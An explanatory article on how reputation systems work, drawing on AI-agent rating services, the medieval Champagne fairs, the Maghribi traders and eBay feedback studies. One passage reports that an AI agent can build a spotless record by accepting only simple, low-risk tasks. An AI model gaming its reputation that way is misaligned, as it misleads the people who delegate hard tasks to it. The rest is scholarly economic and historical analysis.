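# How reputation systems work in societies of agents: observing behaviour, judging it and controlling access

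## The three parts of a reputation system and how they depend on each other

A reputation system collects, combines and distributes feedback about its participants' past behaviour, which others use to decide whether to deal with them. The standard definition this follows comes from Paul Resnick and colleagues, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) restates it. Merchants at medieval fairs relied on such systems, eBay runs one, and developers are now building them for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. In this field, "agent" covers people, firms and software.

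In all these dealings, one party has to rely on another before it can check the work, and the other party could defect, that is, take the gain without doing its own part. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a research program that is assembling a dataset of candidate superconducting materials. Partway through, the program needs to convert some units and finds a conversion tool on a public server run by an unknown operator. Chard and colleagues built a rating service, Cairn, for cases like this.

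Before calling the tool, the program looks it up in Cairn. Suppose nobody has rated the tool yet, so Cairn returns a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, which means "no signal". The program calls the tool anyway, gets wrong figures, and files the lowest possible rating, 0, with a written reason. This is the observation part of the system, in which someone sees the conduct, links it to a particular tool and reports it.

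The second part is judgment, the rule that turns a history into a verdict or score that others share. Cairn's formula lowers the tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458 after one bad report, because the designers did not want a single report, which might be malicious or mistaken, to decide the score. Ten such reports in quick succession would lower it to about 0.18. The third part is access, which can mean partners, customers, prices, roles or the right to take part at all. Another program that needs a converter reads the score and chooses a different tool, or follows a rule that forbids it to call anything with so low a score. Either way, the operator loses users.

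Other designs divide the work similarly. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for agents that write and review software, has verification regimes for the evidence, "reputation cards" that keep a separate record of an agent for each context, and a policy engine that governs decisions such as how to check a patch before adding it to a codebase.

Researchers disagree a little on what reputation systems are for. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007), in *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision*, treat the score mainly as help for people deciding whether to transact, and call the incentive for good behaviour "a natural side effect". Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, give the two purposes equal weight, describing a reputation mechanism as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. The second view is more useful for finding out why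 a system fails, because a record might predict quite accurately who will cheat and still deter nobody if a bad record has no consequences.

### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold set by the party handing over the task. This threshold varies with the task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still be turned down.

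(The same authors also define trust as a degree of belief that the agent will do the task properly. The two definitions fit together if one thinks of a belief that has to clear a bar. "Trust" then means the willingness to rely on the agent once the belief has cleared it.)

How reliable a tool must be depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. If a correct conversion brings the user a benefit *b* and a wrong one does harm *c*, relying on the tool is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). For a rough sketch, where *b* and *c* are about equal, that threshold is about 50%. Where an error does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, it is 99%. A tool that is right 95% of the time is therefore reliable enough for the first use but not the second, even if both users agree about its record.

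The distinction also shows how an agent can game its reputation without any false reports. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent can build up a spotless history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. That history is accurate but is little evidence of how the agent would handle hard tasks, so a user who relies on the overall score for a hard task will trust the agent too much.

### Incentives and constraints

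Bad standing can make an action less profitable for an agent, which is an incentive, or remove the option, which is a constraint. Uber, an example that Hu and colleagues use, does both. Passengers may choose someone else over a driver with a low rating, and the platform may deactivate a driver whose rating falls below its threshold, which stops them from taking any passengers.

Economists who study law enforcement also distinguish between deterrence and incapacitation. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, give loss of a driving licence and exclusion from markets as examples of incapacitation. They note that a deterrent has to be larger when detection is less likely, because offenders consider their chance of being caught. That chance does not affect the right size of an incapacitating sanction, since its purpose is to keep a dangerous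 party from doing harm.

So an incentive works only on an agent that foresees the loss and cares about it, which is one of eight preconditions that Hu and colleagues list for a working reputation system. A constraint can stop even an agent that foresees nothing. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose that if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, the system should immediately cancel its active permissions down the whole chain of agents it has hired. They also propose milder limits, such as caps on transaction value for agents that are little trusted.

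In practice the categories overlap, because an agent that expects a constraint has an incentive to avoid it. A constraint that depends on reputation applies only after some bad conduct. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) uses "constraint" more narrowly, for technical limits such as a sandbox, which restrict what an agent can do from the start, whatever its record or intentions. A sandbox can prevent the first offence, but it also limits the useful work the agent can do.

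### When honesty pays

A small model, this reference's own illustration, ties the parts together. An agent can cheat and gain *g*. If it loses access as a result, the loss costs it *L*, the value of the business it will no longer get. Someone first has to see the cheating and report it, which happens with probability *d*. Given a report, the judgment comes out right with probability *j*. Given a correct verdict, others act on it with probability *x*. Honesty pays if

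*g* ≤ *d* · *j* · *x* · *L*

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication does not assume that the parts fail independently.

Suppose *g* is 10 and *L* is 40. If each part works 80% of the time, the expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 40, or 20.5, about twice the gain. If each part works 60% of the time, the expected loss is only 8.6, less than the gain, even though no single part looks broken. With three equally reliable parts, the break-even point is about 63%.

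If each of the three parts works 60% of the time, a designer could restore deterrence by perfecting any one of them, since 0.6 × 0.6 × 40 is 14.4. But if one part works less than 25% of the time, perfecting the other two will not restore deterrence.

A system that punishes with fines can raise *L* directly. Polinsky and Shavell recount Gary Becker's argument that a state can save money by raising the fine and catching fewer offenders, while the expected fine stays the same. A reputation system has less room to raise *L*, because *L* depends on what the agent's future business is worth. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model reputation as a kind of capital. Their agent stays honest as long as the future business it would lose, together with the cost of starting again, outweighs the one-off gain, so *L* is smaller where a new identity is easy to get. They also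 find that a better reputation brings the agent more business, and an agent that cheats can take a share of the business it is handling. Both *g* and *L* therefore grow with reputation, so a long clean record does not by itself make the next dealing safer.

The inequality so far assumes that honest agents lose nothing. Suppose instead that an honest agent loses access with probability *f*, because someone accuses it falsely or the judgment misfires. Only the difference between the two risks deters, and the condition becomes

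*g* ≤ (*d* · *j* · *x* − *f*) · *L*

With each part at 80%, an *f* of 0.1 lowers the right-hand side from 20.5 to 16.5. An *f* of 0.3 lowers it to 8.5, which makes cheating profitable even though the system still excludes cheats slightly more than half the time. Agents have less reason to be honest when they stand a fair chance of punishment either way.

Polinsky and Shavell give the equivalent result for courts. A wrongful conviction weakens deterrence just as a wrongful acquittal does, because it narrows the gap between the punishment the guilty can expect and the punishment the innocent can expect. Framing innocent people has the same effect. Wrongful convictions also discourage people from taking part in worthwhile activities, a harm that the inequality leaves out.

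*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much penalties for complaints hurt honest sellers in a simulated market. Language models wrote the product listings, and the platform saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. Honest sellers kept 91% of their sales under a strong flat penalty, and 100% under the paper's own penalty, which ignored complaints up to roughly the background rate of mistakes. That tolerance lets a careful liar fabricate a little and stay just below the limit, but by the paper's calculation the harm stays small unless complaints become almost indistinguishable from noise.

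### What each part needs from the others

*d*, *j* and *x* cannot be adjusted independently, because each part of a reputation system needs something that another part supplies.

Judging an agent requires evidence that can be traced to that agent. This takes work even for a simple web service. Cairn ignores record numbers and sort orders in web addresses so that ratings of the same service accumulate in one place instead of being spread over hundreds of near-duplicates. Tracing is harder when agents delegate, because if A hires B, B hires C and the result is bad, A may never have observed C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, which helps only as far as A can rely on B's checking. They also worry that a trustworthy agent could faithfully carry out a malicious instruction and then be blamed for it. In the model, misattribution lets the guilty agent escape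 punishment and may cause an innocent one to be punished.

Access decisions need a judgment that others share. If *x* is the share of future partners who turn a cheat away, and *d* and *j* are both 0.8, then *x* has to be at least 0.39, so roughly two in five partners must know the verdict and act on it. A modeller can assume much of this agreement. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), each agent assigns reputations individually, but the whole population follows one social norm. A working system has to get the verdict to the people who need it, and publishing it may not be enough. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn with descriptions of tasks, the tool or data source that an agent had used appeared in the first five results only 34% of the time if its record was mostly bad, compared with 72% for the rest. Reports of failure resembled the search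 text less than reports of success did, so finding no warning does not mean that there is no problem.

A score can also be visible to everyone but measure the wrong thing. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They found a correlation of 0.02 between these grades and the platform's own "karma" points. Three comments per agent is a small sample, and the model may have misjudged some of them, but a correlation so close to zero is hard to explain if karma tracks quality at all.

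Observation needs reporters who have a reason to report. Filing a report takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. According to Chard and colleagues, early reputation systems for web services remained prototypes because too few users rated anything. They propose having a small language model rate each tool call automatically, which removes the effort but doesn't prevent lying. In their simulations, slanderers who gave every peer a zero did almost no harm while they were a minority. As the slanderers became nearly as numerous as the honest raters, the system abruptly began to flag nearly all honest agents as bad.

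*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes to punish false reports directly. A dishonest reporter loses part of a deposit, some of its own reputation, and entry to future coalitions. These penalties combine incentive and constraint, and the threat of losing access gives agents a reason to report their observations honestly. But the penalties apply only after the system has detected a lie, so someone must also monitor the reporters.

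Access also determines who is observed next. Chard and colleagues tested this by changing how simulated agents chose whom to call and measuring how well the scores identified persistent liars. Their measure was F1, which is 1 when a test identifies every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose at random, 0.94 when they chose peers in proportion to their scores, and 0.07 when they called only peers above a fixed score. Peers below that score got no calls, so there was no new evidence about them.

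That last figure measures detection, not harm, and a liar that nobody calls does little damage. The greater harm is to an honest agent whose score has been pushed below the threshold by a few false reports, since it gets no further dealings in which to clear itself. Cairn's gradual forgetting of old ratings doesn't help. A bad score moves back towards 0.5 from below while the confidence attached to it falls, and the filter required both a score of at least 0.5 and a minimum level of confidence.

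Agents at the top of the scale get too little scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues count cheaper monitoring among the benefits of trust, so *d* falls for the agents with the best records. If *j* and *x* are 0.8 in the model and a partner halves *d* for a trusted agent from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected penalty falls to 10.2, just above the gain of 10. To counter reduced scrutiny, Yang and colleagues increase the penalty for each complaint as reputation rises, up to about 4.6 times as severe for the most trusted sellers. They assumed rather than measured the rate at which scrutiny declines, so it is more certain that penalties should rise with reputation than by how much.

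Each dependency invites its own failure:

| Dependency | Failure it invites | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment needs evidence that points to a particular agent | Credit or blame lands on the wrong agent | *j* falls, *f* rises |
| Access decisions need a judgment that others share | Cheats find partners who have not heard the verdict or do not accept it | *x* falls |
| Observation needs reporters with a reason to report honestly | Silence, slander or false praise | *d* and *j* fall, *f* rises |
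| Access decides who is observed next | Excluded agents cannot clear their names, and trusted agents escape scrutiny | *d* falls, wrong verdicts last |

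## Merchant judges at the medieval Champagne fairs

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at a yearly cycle of six fairs in Champagne, now part of north-eastern France. Flemish and French traders brought cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. Some merchants carried only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, and a merchant who broke such a promise might be hundreds of miles away by then.

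Hu and colleagues count these fairs among the earliest reputation systems, an idea that draws heavily on *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* by Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990). The paper models how merchants could stay honest with no state to enforce their contracts. In the model, a private judge keeps a record of unpaid damages. Historians have since disputed that the fairs worked this way, but the model is unusually complete because it gives everyone involved a reason to do their part, including those who have to report and check.

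Each deal in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1, and this profit is the unit for all later amounts. If both cheat, each earns 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. In a single deal, a trader therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other trader does.

Traders who rarely meet twice can stay honest if everyone knows how everyone else behaved, because a cheat's next partner can punish the cheat on the victim's behalf. Milgrom and colleagues model trade without that knowledge. Two endless lines of traders move past each other, so nobody meets the same partner twice or hears what a partner did before, and every trader cheats at every opportunity. Telling all traders how everyone has behaved would solve the problem but cost too much, and traders would still need a reason to check a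 partner's record, turn away a cheat and report a loss they cannot undo.

### One round with the judge

With the judge in place, a round goes as follows:

1. Before dealing, each trader may pay a fee *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid damages on record. Both traders learn the answers, and each sees whether the other asked.
2. They trade, and each chooses to be honest or to cheat.
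3. A victim may appeal to the judge, which costs the victim *C*. Only a trader who paid for a query in step 1 may appeal.
4. The judge investigates and, by assumption, always finds the truth. If an honest trader had a cheating partner, the judge awards damages *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Nobody can force payment.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge enters the unpaid award in a permanent record.

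Only the two traders saw what happened, so the judge relies on the victim's appeal for observation. The judge then rules on the dispute, and the record makes that judgment available to strangers. In the next round, a trader's new partner controls access by querying the record for a fee and refusing to deal with anyone who owes an unpaid award.

The judge answers a query by saying only whether a trader has unpaid awards, so a trader who cheated ten times and paid all ten awards looks the same as one who never cheated. This is enough in the model because having to pay damages deters cheating, and the threat of exclusion makes cheats pay.

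### When the system holds

The strategy in which traders query, deal honestly, appeal when cheated and pay any damages is an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − *Q*) · *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)]

Here *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the present value of earning 1 in the next round, and it is close to 1 when trade is frequent. The function *f* (not the false-exclusion probability of the previous section) is what it costs a payer to hand over a given sum. This cost can exceed the sum, for example when a merchant's wealth is in land that is hard to sell.

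The left side is the value of future access. A trader in good standing earns 1 − *Q* per round, while one with an unpaid award earns nothing. Good standing is therefore worth (1 − *Q*)(*δ* + *δ*² + …) from the next round onwards, which adds up to the left side. A cheat will pay damages only if they cost less than this.

The right side sets a minimum for the damages, *J*. Cheating earns *α* − 1 more than honesty, so paying the damages must cost the cheat at least that much. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of appealing, so *J* ≥ *C*. Since *f* rises with the sum paid, this is the same as *f*(*J*) ≥ *f*(*C*).

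Suppose that *Q* = 0.2, *C* = 0.5, *α* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, and that half of any payment is lost in the transfer, so *f*(*J*) = 2*J*. Future access is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. The minimum is the larger of 2 and 1, so any award that costs the cheat between 2 and 7.2 will work, and the victim receives half of what the cheat pays. If trade becomes rarer and *δ* drops to 0.7, future access is worth only 1.87. No award works then, because the minimum of 2 is more than the cheat would pay to keep trading.

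Milgrom and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which *α* = 7, *C* = 3 and the query fee is a third of the profit, while *δ* is still 0.9 and the transfer loss is still half. Both sides of the condition equal 6, so the system can only just be sustained.

In the model, all three probabilities in the deterrence inequality equal 1, because victims always appeal, the judge never errs and every partner checks. With a less reliable judge, damages would have to be larger to deter cheating. If only half of valid appeals succeeded, damages in the first example would have to cost the cheat at least 4, which is still below 7.2. In the extreme case they would have to cost 12, and the cheat would leave rather than pay.

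### Why traders pay for queries that find nothing

When the system works, nobody cheats, so no query reveals an unpaid award. A trader might then skip the query to save the fee. Later partners would not find out, so they could not punish him with a boycott. If everyone stopped checking, a cheat could leave an award unpaid without penalty.

This is why only traders who have queried can appeal. A trader who skips the query cannot claim damages, and the partner can see this and cheat without risk. Skipping the query therefore saves the trader 0.2 but loses an honest deal worth 1. Checking mainly protects other people, by giving traders a reason to stay in good standing, but this rule gives each trader a personal reason to check. Damages likewise give victims a reason to report cheating, since a victim who appeals gets back at least the cost of the appeal.

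The fee also pays the judge in rounds without disputes. In equilibrium no disputes arise, so *Q* is the only cost traders bear. They never pay for an appeal or lose value in a transfer, but both costs must be low enough for the threat to be believable.

Milgrom and colleagues concede that merchants at the real fairs did not have to query a judge before making a contract. They argue that control of entry served the same purpose, because the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing. A merchant could then presume that anyone inside had paid any damages they owed.

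### A judge who takes bribes

A judge who keeps the only record can also abuse it. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from a trader with a clean record and threatens to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid award. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the trader cannot warn anyone else.

Even so, there is an equilibrium in which the judge makes no such demand, because traders expect that once they pay, the judge will come back every round and take everything they could earn. A trader who gives in therefore has no future profits to protect, and might as well cheat the current partner and refuse to pay damages. This makes paying even a tiny bribe worth at most *α* − *Q* now and nothing later. A trader who refuses misses one round of trade but earns 1 − *Q* in every later round. In the first example, paying is worth at most 2.8 and refusing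 is worth 7.2, so the trader refuses, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing.

In the extreme case, giving in is worth 6.67 to a trader and refusing is worth only 6. So, at least under these strategies, the judge can extort traders in the same community that can only just deter them from cheating.

Milgrom and colleagues do not solve the harder problem of bribery. A trader who has not paid an earlier award could bribe the judge to hide this, cheat the next partner and share the proceeds with the judge. A trader facing extortion can refuse to pay, but a bribe benefits both the trader and the judge, at the expense of a stranger who paid for a report and received a false one.

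### The Maghribi traders' letters

The judge's record also covers only one trading centre. A merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne in good standing. Milgrom and colleagues count this lack of links between centres as a weakness of their model. The economic historian Avner Greif has studied a group that passed information along its trade routes.

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents abroad, who could misreport a sale or keep the money. Hundreds of their letters survive in the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. About 15% of the letters' content is about how other traders behaved, according to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012).

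When word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily cut ties with him, according to Greif's reading of the letters, although he had not harmed them. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that he cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. A cheat could regain good standing in the judge's system by paying what he owed, but gossip by letter included no fixed procedure for restoring a trader's standing, apparently even after he had answered the charge.

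Greif explains the refusals without assuming any loyalty to the victim. If every merchant believes that nobody will hire a known cheat, the cheat has little future business to lose and is more likely to cheat again. Each merchant then does better by hiring someone else, so the boycott holds without anyone punishing those who break it. The belief that only the victim will react would also sustain itself, because a known cheat would then have as much to lose as anyone and other merchants would have no reason to avoid him. Greif argues that merchants in Genoa held this second belief and depended more on courts and on lasting ties between one merchant and one agent.

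Collective refusal also gave the Maghribis a reason to hire each other, because an outsider had less to gain from a good reputation among them and was therefore a riskier agent. Only about 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims, although people of different faiths often did business together in that society. The system saved the Maghribis the cost of a judge but made it harder for them to hire the best agent available.

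### What the historians dispute

*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) rejects outright the view that the fairs' judges were private. The counts who ruled Champagne appointed officials called fair-wardens, whom records first mention in 1174. By the 1260s the wardens could fine merchants, jail them and confiscate their goods. Merchants could also go to the count's ordinary courts, town courts or church courts, and could appeal against the wardens to higher state courts. Foreign merchants chose to use the town courts, which had reason to treat them well because court fees were the towns' only regular income.

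The wardens' power was much weaker outside Champagne. After about 1260 they could write to the authorities in a town where a debtor was staying and, after at least three letters, threaten to ban that town's merchants from the fairs. London's authorities put them off for seven years, and Florence's once replied that they were too busy. In 1299–1300, when a Florentine debtor was in London, the wardens threatened the merchants of London rather than those of Florence, because London's mayor had declined to collect the debt.

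Edwards and Ogilvie found no sign that the wardens used such bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, although by then the fairs had been the most important in Europe for about eighty years. They suggest that debtors paid because they could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and the fairs were too profitable to give up.

In a related criticism, Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls it a myth that European merchants made their own code, the "law merchant", and argues that they had little need of a specialised law. This criticism weakens the model less, because the model requires only a judge and traders who agree on what counts as cheating.

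Greif's 2012 reply is about the Maghribis, not the private judges of Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie had argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of his examples showed a coalition and that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents. Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif answered that he had never denied the use of courts, and that the question was how far courts restrained agents abroad. By his count, at most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection record court disputes over trade.

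Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the Geniza would miss cases heard in Muslim courts, whose records were in Arabic script, but Greif pointed out that it contains many Arabic legal papers on other matters. The low count of court cases is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a court that deterred cheating very well would also leave few cases, as Greif notes. His evidence about what the courts could do is stronger. One merchant, whose partner had sent neither accounts nor money since about 1075, sued only in 1085, after hearing that the partner was in Fustat. Courts also supported reputation by making misconduct public and helping to define it. On this evidence, Greif seems to me to have the better case about the Maghribis, but that doesn't show that the Champagne fairs had private judges.

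### What survives of the model

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs are not an example of long-distance trade without public courts, so they don't prove that private enforcement is enough. The model by Milgrom and colleagues still shows that a record keeper without police powers can keep traders honest under stated conditions. They themselves called it a stylization that belongs to no particular place or date.

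The left side of the condition also fits the historians' account. A merchant who has already left will pay only if future access is worth more than the debt, whether a private judge or a count's official makes the award. Under the count's officials, bad standing took effect through the risk of arrest on returning to Champagne, so other merchants did not need to check a debtor's record or refuse to deal with him. Without the query fee, future access in the first example would be worth 9 instead of 7.2. Milgrom and colleagues see this saving as the main advantage of state enforcement, provided that the courts cost no more to run than the judge.

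Their analysis of extortion applies to rulers too. The counts earned a large income from the fairs, which gave them a reason to protect foreign merchants. In 1285 Champagne passed to the French crown, which had wars to pay for. The crown arrested Italian merchants in 1291, released them for money, and made them pay again in at least five later years up to 1311. In January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods.

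Tax income from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. New taxes may have inflated the earlier figure, but the later one is also well below the 5,800 livres of about 1275. War with Flanders also kept Flemish merchants away, so the drop cannot be attributed to extortion alone. In the model, a judge refrains from extortion because he would lose more in fees than he could gain from the threat. The crown had other uses for the merchants' money and was apparently willing to lose the fees.

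## Buyer and seller feedback on eBay

In February 1996, a few months after its first auction, the online marketplace eBay began inviting its users to rate each other. It used simple arithmetic to turn the ratings into a score, in place of the judge in the Champagne model.

*Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) describes eBay's early feedback system. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each choose to rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add one line of text. A trader's score was the number of different users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. eBay showed the seller's score on each item's page, and a buyer who disliked it could go elsewhere. Apart from pursuing fraud, eBay imposed no penalty for a bad record, so the system relied almost entirely on incentives.

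Buyers took most of the risk, because they paid before the seller shipped anything. They also had little chance to punish a seller who cheated them themselves. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 sellers over five months of 1999 and found that 89% of the buyer-seller pairs traded only once. A seller who cheated one buyer could lose much business only if other buyers heard about it.

### Almost nothing but praise

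Resnick and Zeckhauser took 36,233 items that sold on eBay in early 1999 and looked for ratings over the following six weeks. Buyers had rated the seller in 51.7% of the sales, and sellers had rated the buyer in 60.6%. Of the buyers' ratings, 99.1% were positive and 0.6% were negative.

The first result is surprising because buyers could not collect damages by leaving a rating and gained little else from it. Resnick and Zeckhauser think that many people rated out of courtesy, much as they would say thank you. Courtesy could also explain why the ratings were so good, since polite people often stay silent rather than criticize.

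The few bad ratings were still informative. Resnick and Zeckhauser fitted a statistical model that uses a seller's past ratings to predict the chance of a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. The chance was 1.91% for a newcomer and 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no bad ones. Three bad ratings raised the established seller's chance to 0.53%. If all three were negative, the seller's eBay score would drop only from 100 to 97, although the predicted risk had almost tripled. eBay offered no way to search for negative comments, so a buyer had to scroll through all the praise to find them.

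### What a good record was worth

Sellers with good records often get higher prices, but they may also take better photographs or answer questions faster. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) used a controlled experiment to separate the effect of the record from that of the seller's other qualities. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual identity and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established identity, a difference of 8.1% of the selling price. In a 2003 draft, the researchers put the premium at 7.6% and judged it reasonable for the risk that buyers ran.

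A rough calculation shows how much cheating such a premium could deter. Suppose a seller takes a buyer's money and ships nothing, gaining the full price of one item. If the buyer is certain to report this and the report wipes out the premium, the seller loses 8.1% of the price on every later sale, so the loss exceeds the gain after 13 sales. If only half of cheated buyers report, the expected loss exceeds the gain after 25. The premium could therefore restrain a busy dealer but not someone who planned to sell ten more things and leave. This estimate is optimistic, because one bad rating among hundreds would hardly wipe out the premium.

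In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers who had one or two negative ratings with new sellers who had none, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. Buyers may have distrusted all newcomers about equally, or may not have looked past the score. The experiments cover one dealer and one kind of cheap collectible, so the 8.1% might not hold for other goods, such as laptops. Resnick and colleagues also reviewed fifteen earlier studies of other goods. Some found that positive ratings raised prices and others found no effect. Results for negative ratings were similarly mixed.

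A first negative rating seems to matter for sellers with more of a track record. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) traced sellers' feedback histories in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. In the 2010 published version, they report that the growth rate of sellers' weekly sales fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did less damage. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay, though they could return under a new identity.

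These figures don't show that the rating caused the drop in sales, because a seller who becomes careless may get a bad rating and lose customers for the same reason. Later complaints may have arrived faster because the seller had stopped trying or because, as Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested, buyers are more willing to criticise someone whom others have already criticised.

Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers who left had received negative ratings at a higher rate just before leaving than over their whole time on eBay. We would expect this from the calculation above, because a seller with few sales left has little to lose by cheating. But it would also happen if bad ratings drove sellers out.

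### Why unhappy buyers kept quiet

A buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one in return. eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could wait to see the buyer's rating and then give a similar one. About 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and a trader's score combined the ratings from both roles, so a negative rating received as a buyer might hurt that person's later sales.

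Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for signs of retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did. If they rated independently, the correlation should be about the same whoever went first. Where both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with one of their own, but three days to leave a negative rating after a positive one.

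The ratings would also agree when a deal annoys both sides, for example because the parcel gets lost, but this would not easily explain why agreement depended so much on who rated first.

Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of it did most of the harm, because buyers who expected retaliation said nothing or waited for the seller to rate first. In the deterrence inequality, this fear lowered *d*, the chance that someone reports the cheating.

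The 1999 data suggest that fear of retaliation explains only part of buyers' reluctance to complain. A seller who had already left a positive rating had largely lost the means to retaliate, so buyers should have felt freer to complain. But Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers left a neutral or negative rating in only 0.07% of these deals, compared with 0.81% when satisfied sellers waited or left no rating. Buyers may have felt obliged to return a positive rating, or the sellers who rated promptly may have given better service.

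Sellers were much more likely to rate a buyer who had already rated them (87% of the time, compared with 51% otherwise), and many promised buyers a good rating in exchange for one. These exchanges recorded many deals that really had gone well, so removing every link between buyers' and sellers' ratings would have lost some accurate feedback.

### Two redesigns in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to repair its feedback system and compared two options. The first was "blind" feedback, in which nobody would see either rating until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. The second would keep the public ratings as they were and let the buyer add a detailed rating of the seller, which the seller could not see or answer.

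Other sites already used blind feedback. On MercadoLivre, eBay's affiliate in Brazil, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on the US site. But Brazilian buyers may have had worse postal service or different manners, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of blind feedback. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, allows a better comparison because it switched to blind feedback in May 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and the programmers received fewer ratings.

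To compare the designs under equal conditions, Bolton and colleagues ran a simulated market with 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for one seller's item. The seller saw the price and then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%. A perfect item was worth between 100 and 300 units of money to the winning buyer. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit and gave the buyer 1% of that value, so skimping usually cost the buyer more than it saved the seller. The software collected the payment automatically, so sellers never had an honest reason to rate a buyer badly. Leaving a rating cost 1 unit.

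| | Old system | Blind feedback | Detailed ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that the buyer rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sales that the seller rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality (at least 90%) from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in value from trade over the old system | – | 16%, not statistically significant | 27% |

Under the old system, the students achieved 47% of the value that perfect trading would have produced. Buyers punished very poor quality under every system, but both redesigns made them harsher about middling quality, between 40% and 99%. Scores therefore became a better guide to what the next buyer would get. Under the old system, trusting a seller was worthwhile only if the seller's score was at least 6. Under either redesign a score of 1 was enough, which made it easier for new sellers to get started.

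Quality and prices collapsed in the last rounds under all three systems, because better information could not help once sellers had no future sales to protect.

eBay chose the detailed ratings and introduced them worldwide in May 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only averages, and only after a seller had at least ten ratings, so that the seller could not tell who had given which.

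The new ratings exposed some of the complaints that buyers had been hiding. About 15% of the buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still gave that seller a positive public one. Sellers retaliated with a negative rating in only 0.4% of these cases, compared with 47% when the buyer's public rating was also negative.

### The 2008 rule change

In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving anything but positive ratings for buyers. A seller who was unhappy with a buyer could only withhold a rating. When it announced the change, eBay said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did and that many buyers gave up on the site after receiving a retaliatory rating.

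Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used this change to test whether better observation improves conduct. They collected three years of records on about 15,000 users of the US site and measured conduct by the detailed ratings. The new rule had not altered this measure, because buyers could already give those ratings without fear.

Immediately after the change, the share of positive public ratings fell for users who mainly sold, by about 0.7 percentage points in the estimate that Klein and colleagues prefer, but did not change for users who mainly bought. Klein and colleagues think buyers were now reporting bad service that had taken place before the change.

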